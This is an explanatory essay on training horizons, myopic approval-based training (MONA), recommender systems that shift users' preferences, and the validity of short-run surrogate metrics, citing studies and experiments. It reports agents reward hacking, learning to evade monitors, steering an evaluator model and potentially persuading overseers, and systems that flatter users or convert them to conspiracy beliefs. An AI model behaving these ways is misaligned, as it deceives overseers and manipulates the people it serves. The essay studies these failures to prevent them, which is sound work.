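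In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined what happens when the approval comes from a learned model. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The first two columns of figures below come from the original team's released results for neural-network agents, and the last column comes from Heath's best run.

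| Share of episodes | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might bring back either the intended behaviour or the hacking. Heath also reran the simpler version without a neural network, but did not repeat the original neural-network runs at full length.

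Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. They started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. It unlearned the habit and learned to deliver one box about as quickly as an agent trained from scratch. This supports the theorem's explanation that MONA removes the agent's incentive to use the hack.

A longer horizon does not always produce the expected hack. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored several ways of colluding but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers think the learning set-up was probably at fault, so they treat the result as inconclusive.

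### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. An assistant that flatters a user gets its reward at once, so MONA does not discourage the flattery. In the programming experiment, the agent could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that developers can often detect such hacks more easily than hacks spread over many steps, if each step is small enough to evaluate accurately. For a very capable agent, the steps might have to be very small.

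MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead. They think MONA may become necessary when agents can hide their failures from any monitor. Using a monitor's output in ordinary training can make failures harder to detect, because an agent may learn to evade the monitor instead of dropping the behaviour.

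How developers construct the approval is just as important. In the safest version, the overseer judges whether an action would help them finish the task. In a less restrictive version, the overseer estimates how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might foresee that a hidden hack would raise the final score and bid accordingly. The overseer would then approve the hack without knowing it was there.

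In the extreme case, the overseer waits for the actual result and works backwards to judge the agent's earlier steps, which recreates ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues tested a milder case in their third experiment. After the agent's first step, they had a frozen model finish the task and used the result as approval for that step. The agent learned to steer the frozen model, and multi-step hacking returned. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer to base approval on forecasts rather than on actual or simulated results.

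### The dispute between Ngo and Shah

In 2020 the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether myopic training solves the problem or only moves it to the overseer. Ngo was sceptical of the approach, while Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, defended it.

Ngo's first objection was practical. In ordinary training, a supervisor only has to recognise a good outcome, and the training algorithm identifies which actions led to it. AlphaGo could learn from wins and losses. If someone had needed to judge every move as it was made, Ngo argued, the project might have taken years or decades longer. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary supervisor can wait for the reply before giving a reward, but under myopic training the supervisor must decide at once whether sending it was a good idea.

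Ngo also argued that myopic training has no special power to prevent long-term planning. Take any approval function M. There is always a reward function for which an agent with a long horizon would value each action at exactly M:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′).

For example, suppose an action has an approval of 5 and leads to a state where the best available approval is 4. With γ = 0.9, its reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. The long-horizon agent adds the 3.6 it expects from what follows, for a total of 5. Both agents therefore prefer the same actions, so if planning far ahead helps one choose well, it helps the other too.

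Shah agreed with the mathematics and agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. But the equivalence applies to a reward carefully built from approval, whereas developers usually write a simple reward and let the agent find out how to maximise it. Shah argued that small errors in such a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, but that small errors in approval probably would not. For example, a person watching a racing boat go round in circles to collect points would not have approved of the turns. On the practical objection, nobody can wait a century to reward an action, so someone has to forecast its effects. Shah did not want to leave that forecast to an agent whose judgement of what is good nobody could yet trust.

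Ngo replied that a useful overseer must look so far ahead that the original problem returns. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the book includes propaganda that would sway the overseer. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts how the book will continue, reads the propaganda in that prediction, and is swayed into giving the paragraph more approval. A vaguer forecast would avoid this but might also be useless. An overseer of rocket construction, for example, has to know months in advance which bolts the rocket will need.

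Much of the disagreement is about how errors spread. Suppose a reward function overrates one state by 1 point per step. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches this state and stays there gains up to 100 undeserved points, so it will give up a lot of other reward to get there. If an overseer overrates a single action by 1 point, a myopic agent gains that point for taking the action but nothing for getting into a position to take it, so the error stays small. However, if the overseer is wrong about which states are valuable, every step towards an overrated state will earn too much approval, and the myopic agent will go there as well.

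Shah and Ngo eventually agreed that their main difference was whether people can approve actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought they often can, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. Shah also expected overseers to remain more capable than the agents they train, with AI systems helping them judge. Ngo was also considering capable overseers, but doubted that they could train an agent to find new strategies without predicting where those strategies lead.

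The later experiments support part of each position. In the programming task, MONA removed the incentive for the trick with trivial tests even though the grader did not have to foresee it, which is consistent with Shah's argument. Hacking returned when approval was based on outcomes, which fits Ngo's warning that an overseer who takes the consequences into account passes on the distortions in them. None of the experiments tested an overseer who had to forecast months of work.

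Approval also becomes risky if an agent adds it up over a long horizon. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a simple example in which even slightly confusing means with ends leads to a badly misaligned policy. Approval rewards means by design. Suppose an overseer gives 1 point for picking up a key because the key opens a door worth 5. A myopic agent has no reason to drop the key, since dropping it earns nothing immediately. A long-horizon agent could drop it and pick it up a hundred times, earning far more than the door is worth.

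### When only a long horizon favours influence

Short windows encouraged harm in the cases in earlier sections but prevented it in these experiments. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) reconciles such findings by studying people whose preferences change, partly because of an AI system's actions.

One of their examples is a man called Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. Doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system stops, he returns to his original outlook. Bob's ratings depend on his outlook at the time:

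| Bob's outlook | Rating if the system does nothing | Rating if it shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, as recommenders do when they count clicks. Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing earns more, with 20 against 0. Over three steps, showing conspiracy theories earns more, with 100 against 30, and over ten steps it earns 800 against 100. A short horizon protects Bob because it ends before the high ratings that follow his conversion outweigh the low first one.

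Measuring for longer would not reveal an error here, since every rating accurately records what Bob thinks at that moment. The problem is treating the converted Bob's ratings as a reason to convert him. Carroll and colleagues show that one cannot judge from the ratings alone whether such influence is wrong. In a second example with exactly the same ratings, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge but is glad of the later ones, and many people would call the influence helpful.

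### When only a short horizon favours influence

Their clickbait example shows the opposite. A misleading headline gets a higher immediate rating than an honest one, but the reader then trusts the site less. Suppose a trusting reader rates clickbait 7 and an honest headline 5, while a reader who has just been misled rates an honest headline only 1, but reading it restores their trust.

A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, which earns 7, over an honest headline, which earns 5. Over two steps, clickbait followed by an honest headline earns 8 and two honest headlines earn 10, so the system should not begin with clickbait. As in the game Last Moment, a fixed window would still encourage clickbait at the last step, while a moving window of two steps or more would not. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons.

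Lengthening the horizon to remove one kind of influence can introduce another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a recommender with a longer horizon might stop showing clickbait and instead learn to make its users addicted, which takes more steps but brings reward for longer. It is not known how often real recommenders learn such strategies.

### Three effects of a longer horizon

Carroll and colleagues separate three ways in which lengthening the horizon can change the incentive to influence people:

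- It makes more kinds of influence possible. An agent whose training covers fewer than N steps cannot carry out a plan that needs N steps.
- It gives influence more time to repay its initial cost, as in Bob's case.
- It can reveal costs that arrive late, as with clickbait.

The first two effects make a long horizon more dangerous, and the third makes it safer. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether shorter or longer horizons are safer partly because they had different effects in mind.

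Their Theorem 1 states when the second effect must eventually win. It covers a person with two possible outlooks, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after influence, in a world with finitely many states and no chance events, where the change of outlook is permanent. Let r̄ be the average rating per step in the long run, s₀ the starting state and s₁ the state just after the influence. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive ε

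r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the person. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy influences the person.

This is because the initial loss from influence is limited, while its advantage keeps adding up. If influence loses 1,000 points at first and then gains 0.1 per step, the total gain exceeds the loss after 10,000 steps. Bob's conversion is not permanent, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, but the arithmetic is the same. Compared with doing nothing, it loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later one. The theorem does not imply that the influence is harmful, since a good tutor might satisfy the same condition. It also does not apply to clickbait, where the average rating is lower after influence.

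A medium horizon is not always a safe compromise. In another of their examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence costs 10 at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time:

| Steps counted | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who checked only horizons of 5 and 16 steps would find no incentive to influence at either and might wrongly assume that the horizons between them were safe. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the best choice switches with every added step, although they expect such cases to be rare in practice.

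### When a one-step system has a long horizon

A system may also look more myopic than it is. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2016 YouTube recommender that picked each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. It chose one video at a time, but its predictions came from records of everything the user watched afterwards. Each time a company retrains such a system on the results of deployment, the predictions reflect the latest policy, and the policy then improves using those predictions. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, this cycle converges to the best long-horizon policy. Like an outer selection loop, it lengthens the real horizon without changing the nominal one. Prediction errors and changing audiences weaken the effect in practice.

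A short horizon also offers no protection if the action changes the person before they rate it. Suppose the system takes one step and Bob then rates it. He gives it 10 if it does nothing, but 100 if it has converted him to conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF partly resembles this case, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

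Using only Bob's original ratings would prevent the conversion. But if training began after he had become a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would favour keeping him one, even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule that permits only policies that every version of a person rates at least as highly as having no AI system at all. In Bob's case, this rule permits only doing nothing. Each of the eight objectives they compare either encourages some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings.

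MONA's use of approval can help in both examples. In the clickbait case, the immediate reward favours the misleading headline by 2 points, and the later loss of trust removes 4. An overseer who foresees more than half of that loss will steer the agent to the honest headline. In Bob's case, the immediate reward already favours doing nothing by 110 points, so the overseer only has to avoid adding a bonus of more than 110 for converting him. But an overseer who forecast Bob's ratings over the next nine steps would add 810, the difference between 900 and 90, and the agent would convert him. MONA therefore protects Bob only if the overseer refuses to count the ratings he would give after conversion. That is a value judgement, and no choice of horizon can replace it.

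The table sets out which failures each choice of horizon tends to prevent and which it invites.

| Horizon and feedback | Failures it helps prevent | Failures it invites |
|---|---|---|
| One step, immediate reward only | Hacks and influence that pay off only later | Clickbait and other delayed harm; flattery; failure at tasks that need preparation |
| One step, with approval based on forecasts | Multi-step hacks; delayed harm that the overseer foresees | Persuading the overseer; delayed harm that the overseer misses; loss of good but surprising strategies |
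| One step, with approval based on outcomes | Delayed harm that shows up in the outcomes | Multi-step hacks, as in ordinary training |
| Several steps | Harm whose cost falls inside the window | Influence that pays inside the window and costs more after it |
| The whole period | Cut-off faults | Multi-step exploitation of a faulty reward; changing people so that they give higher ratings |

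## How to test whether short-run results stand in for long-run ones

No choice of horizon prevents every failure, and developers can rarely wait years to see a policy's results. They need to know when a result they can measure now is a safe substitute for a later one. Medical researchers call such a substitute a surrogate. A cancer trial, for example, may measure whether a drug shrinks tumours, because survival takes much longer to observe.

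### The condition for a valid surrogate

Let W record which policy a person received (1 for the new one, 0 for the old), S the short-run measure, Y the long-run outcome and X what the researchers knew about the person beforehand. Roughly, S can stand in for Y if the policy affects Y only through S. The statistician Ross Prentice stated the standard version of this condition in 1989:

P(Y | S, X, W = 1) = P(Y | S, X, W = 0).

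In other words, if you already know S and X, you learn nothing more about Y from knowing which policy a person received. This condition resembles H-sufficiency, with S in place of the recorded segments.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the condition can fail in two ways. The policy may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses S, or something hidden may affect both S and Y. Suppose customers with more free time visit the shop's website more this week and all year, so that one extra visit this week is associated with three more over the year. A reminder that brings someone in once adds one visit but no free time. Predicting from the records gives a gain of three visits, but the true gain is one, even though the reminder affects the year's total only through that visit. The rough version of the condition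 is therefore not quite enough, because the records must also be able to show what S causes.

Researchers can test Prentice's condition only if they have data on the treatment (W), the surrogate (S) and the long-run outcome (Y) for the same people. They usually don't have Y, which is why they wanted a surrogate. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) adds that effects that bypass the surrogate are common in practice.

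### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-run measures into one prediction. Their method needs an experiment that records S but not Y, and older records that contain S and Y but not W. It has three steps:

1. In the older records, estimate the average long-run outcome for each combination of short-run results and background: μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. This is the surrogate index.
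2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment from their own S and X.
3. Subtract the old policy's average index from the new policy's.

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra mathematics point and 1 percentage point higher for each extra reading point, the predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

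The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions. First, the groups in the experiment must not differ systematically before treatment, which random assignment ensures. Second, Prentice's condition must hold. Third, the relationship between S and Y must be the same in the experiment as in the older records, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, whose organisers had assigned people at random and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid Riverside's later results and tried to predict this figure from its first few quarters, using records from three other places to build the index. The table compares the index with simply assuming that the average effect so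 far will last.

| Quarters observed | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of results, the index was almost exactly right, while the simple method's estimate was nearly double what it should have been because the early gains faded. One quarter of results was too little for the index. Among people with the same first-quarter results, those in the programme still did 5.2 points better over the nine years, so the first quarter did not capture the programme's whole effect. Among people with the same results over six quarters, the difference was only 0.4 points, well within the range of chance.

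Comparability did not hold when tested. At six quarters, employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among similar people elsewhere. The index still worked, partly because an error that is the same for everyone cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. Without assuming Prentice's condition, the six quarters of data would have been consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

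### An index with the wrong sign

Suppose the shop's records show that one extra visit in week one predicts three more visits over the year, and that this time the link is causal. A new policy adds one visit in week one by sending notifications. The notifications also tire people, which costs five visits later in the year. The surrogate index sees only the first-week visit:

- predicted effect: 3 × 1 = +3
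- true effect: 3 × 1 − 5 = −2

Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. Testing the policy on more customers would only make the +3 more precise.

If the shop had good reason to think that the bypassing effect, from fatigue and any other side effects, changed the result by at most two visits either way, the true effect would be between +1 and +5, and therefore positive. Athey and colleagues derive general bounds of this kind. They also show that if the outcome has no upper or lower limit and nothing restricts the bypassing effect, the data can't rule out any value for the long-run effect.

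The shop could also add a second measure, such as how many people switch notifications off. Athey and colleagues give a similar example where judging by clicks alone overrates a misleading advertisement, and adding time spent on the advertiser's site corrects part of the error. However, the shop can use its old records to learn what switching off predicts only if it has sent notifications before.

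### Heart drugs that suppressed the symptom

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, patients with frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress those beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled patients with at least six premature beats an hour who had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. The researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's premature beats before randomly assigning the patient to that drug or a placebo.

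According to the summary in Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3 per cent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early.

The trial admitted only patients in whom a drug had worked on the surrogate, so those patients would have looked like successes by that measure. The drugs must have done harm in some other way. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe one proposed explanation, which is that the drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart and may make it easier for the signal to circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. A third drug, moricizine, gave similar results in the second part of the trial.

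Evidence against a surrogate can also be overgeneralised. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied CAST's warning to many heart conditions the trial never studied. CAST refuted the surrogate for the drugs and patients it tested, and other combinations needed their own evidence.

### Google's advertising experiments

Showing more ads on a search page usually brings in more money at once, but if the ads are poor, people learn to ignore them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they measured this learning at Google.

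After the test, Hohnhold and colleagues added a period in which both groups saw the same advertisements, so that they could detect slow changes in users' habits. Any difference that remained had to come from what the groups had seen during the test. Running an ordinary test for longer was not enough, because the immediate effect of a change is large and shifts with the season and with other updates, and these shifts can hide a slow change in habits.

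This design gives no answer until the test is over, so the researchers added a second comparison. Each day they showed the new version, for that day only, to a fresh random sample of ordinary users and compared them with people who had been seeing it for weeks. Both groups saw the same thing that day, so a difference in how often they clicked reflected learning, as in the first comparison.

In tests of ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level along a roughly exponential curve each time. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 20 per cent at once, but users eventually click 25 per cent less, with a time constant of 60 days. On day 14, revenue is up by 14 per cent because only 21 per cent of the fall in clicking has happened. In the long run, revenue is down by 10 per cent, since 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. After 90 days,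 78 per cent of the fall has happened, which is enough to estimate where the curve will end.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked drove their learning. Google built a model that predicts the long-run effect from short-run measures of quality, and cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The paper reports that this benefited both users and the business.

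Each study took about three months, so the model was based on very few data points. It predicted the effects of a fairly wide range of changes to the advertising system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. The studies also measured only users' behaviour, not the effects on advertisers.

Three months may be too short in some settings. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on Pandora, a music service, that randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups with different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Estimates from ordinary records, without random assignment, were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

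### How often short and long results disagree

CAST and the advertising studies are well known partly because their results were surprising. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities concluded at a workshop about ordinary product changes. Most thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. They also found that the short-run value of the long-run measure itself was often hard to improve on as a surrogate.

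Reversals were more common in changes to content quality, in pricing and in aggressive attempts to make money from games. Facebook provides a real example similar to the shop's notifications. When it began sending only relevant ones, time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. In another test, Facebook removed some of the terms that lowered the ranking of poor content, such as clickbait. The affected users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

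This evidence is reassuring about small changes over a few months. It is weaker over longer periods, because many harms take more than two months to appear and companies seldom publish systematic comparisons. Companies also tend to stop tests when early results are very bad, so the long tests leave out many of the worst policies.

### Why an old surrogate can fail on a new policy

The effect of any policy on the long-run outcome has two parts:

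long-run effect = β × short-run effect + D.

β is the change in the long-run outcome that goes with one unit of the surrogate, and D is the part of a policy's long-run effect that bypasses the surrogate. Testing a surrogate on past policies shows that β was about right and D was small for those policies, but D could still be large for a policy that works in a new way. If the shop had tested a hundred improvements to its search function and D had been 0 for all of them, the surrogate would have predicted every long-run result correctly and still been wrong about notifications.

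Training makes this worse, as it does with any proxy, because it searches for high scores. Suppose a better search function adds 0.2 visits in week one and does nothing else. The index scores it at +0.6 and the notifications at +3, so training selects the notifications, even though they lose two visits and the search function gains 0.6. Netflix's 95 per cent figure covers changes that staff proposed, not the winners of a search through thousands of policies.

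Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that a surrogate works well only among changes of the same kind. One participant described a team that finds that activity on day 7 correlates with activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but the reason it predicted day-60 activity no longer holds.

Even results from past policies can make short-run effects look more predictive of long-run effects than they are. Suppose a company runs many tests in which both groups receive the same policy. By chance, one group will sometimes contain keener users, who are more active both in the first week and months later. Short-run and long-run differences will then be correlated across tests, although no policy had any effect. One remedy is to split each test's users in half at random and measure the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect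 in the other. Chance differences in one half are then unrelated to those in the other.

### Lengthening the horizon

For a trained agent, the check that takes the least compute is to score the same policies over increasingly long windows and see whether their ranking changes. Developers can also retrain the agent at each horizon, which takes much more compute but shows which behaviour each horizon selects.

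In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) built a check of this kind for language models that set economic policy in simulated economies. They use the term "reward-horizon inversion" for an action that plausibly helps in the long run but scores worse over a short horizon. They chose the actions by hand to test the reward separately from the model's skill, and scored them with a loss that grew as quantities such as inflation and output moved away from their targets. In a simulated recession, a small cut in interest rates raised the loss from 216 to 219 and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248, so a short-horizon reward would teach an agent to do nothing.

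These figures are a warning sign but do not yet show an inversion, because Dubey and colleagues give no long-horizon losses for the same actions. They plan to compare horizons of one, four, eight and twelve quarters. Each comparison will include a run with no action that starts from the same state and has the same later shocks, so that any difference comes from the action.

A series of longer windows can still stop too soon. Suppose the shop's notifications bring one visit in week one and 0.2 a week for the next ten weeks, while fatigue costs 0.1 a week from week three to the end of the year:

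| Weeks counted | Total effect on visits |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 |
| 4 | +1.4 |
| 12 | +2.0 |
| 26 | +0.6 |
| 52 | −2.0 |

A developer who stopped at 12 weeks would conclude that the benefit was growing. Testing longer windows also requires a simulator or long records, and a simulator that doesn't model fatigue would never show the loss. This check also doesn't reveal a proxy fault.

### Keeping a comparison group

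The most direct test is for a company to keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old policy for months or years, because this needs no surrogate and no model of the future. Collis used such a group at Facebook for a nine-year study of advertising, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments are very useful for checking a surrogate.

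A long-run test is also slow and expensive. Engineers must maintain the old version, and its users go without any real improvements. If the new policy is harmful, the users who have it suffer the harm while the company waits for results. Giving the new policy to a small group first reduces that risk but makes small effects harder to detect.

Developers update an assistant many times a year, so after a year the difference between the groups of users being compared reflects a series of updates, and it may be impossible to tell which one caused the harm. Comparing users also provides little information about effects on other people, such as those who receive messages the assistant drafted.

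Google's final step would work well for testing assistants. After two groups had used different versions of an assistant for three months, both would switch to the same version or work without an assistant. If one group then solved fewer problems unaided or followed bad advice more readily, the version it had used before had probably changed the people and not just their answers.

### Examining and valuing what the agent leaves behind

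Developers can also examine the state at the end of the window. For a coding agent, that state is the code, which regression tests can help check. For a purchasing agent, it includes stock, debts and customers' orders. Inspection is quick when developers know what to look for. It would reveal the greedy agent's mark, for example, but not what effect the mark will have later. It also misses anything nobody recorded, such as a customer's loss of trust.

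Running a simulation forward from the state a policy leaves behind can show how good that state is. Dubey and colleagues' simulator can copy an economy exactly, including shocks that are still affecting it. A developer could copy the states that two policies leave behind and let the same third policy continue from each. The result depends on the third policy, since a skilled one may repair damage that an ordinary one would not.

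When many such runs are too expensive, developers can estimate a terminal value from fewer complete runs. They record the state at the end of the window and the reward that followed, then fit a model that predicts the later reward from the state. This is almost the same calculation as the surrogate index, with the end state as S, and it needs the same assumptions, including that the relationship between state and later reward is the same under the new policy.

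To test the estimate, a developer should fit the model without one whole kind of policy, such as notification policies, and see how well it predicts their long-run results. If the developer instead fits the model to some search improvements and tests it on others, it will look more accurate than it is. Hohnhold and colleagues had this problem because several of their few studies tested similar changes. They warn that ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fitting, can then seriously overstate its accuracy.

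Learned value functions already help agents with delayed rewards inside an episode. Dubey and colleagues cite an experiment with text-based games in which a small language model succeeded 59 per cent of the time when trained with a learned value function and 2 per cent when trained without one. But a value function trained only on rewards inside the episode contains no information about what happens after the episode ends.

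### Following people who use AI

For chat assistants, the hardest part is obtaining the long-run outcome. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that researchers should treat an assistant as an intervention and use established psychological scales to measure its effects on people, for example on their loneliness, dependence or confidence in their own abilities. They review several recent randomised trials. Fang and colleagues (2025) measured loneliness and time spent with others over four weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied psychological dependence over four weeks, and Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of flattering assistants over three.

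Such trials can show what an assistant causes, but they last weeks rather than years. People drop out, those who agree to take part may be unusual, and people who know that researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently. Mitchell and colleagues also discuss estimating people's scores from their messages instead of using repeated questionnaires. They warn that these estimates are weak unless researchers validate them carefully. Without validation, the estimates would be another surrogate whose accuracy is unknown.

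In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect later judgements from everyday use, whereas hindsight simulation relies on invented outcomes. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts users to rate a conversation after it ends. If the conversation was about a holiday and BITE later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation by email, it prompts them to say whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

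In a two-week trial of the BITE extension, eight people had 182 recorded conversations, 71 of which led to a second rating. When people changed their rating of how much they trusted an answer, they mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources. The p-value for trust was 0.045, which is weak evidence, especially since users rated six qualities. Six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about a quarter of the time. BITE also requests a second rating only after an event it can detect, so it is likely to miss people whom bad advice persuaded to stay at home.

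None of these studies validates a rating as a surrogate. To do that, researchers would need to randomly assign people to many versions of an assistant, collect immediate ratings, and measure the same people's well-being or skills much later to see whether the versions with higher ratings also had better later results. A trial of two versions gives only one such comparison. Sigerson and colleagues point out that learning an index of short-run measures from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has measures, so an index of ten measures would need at least ten.
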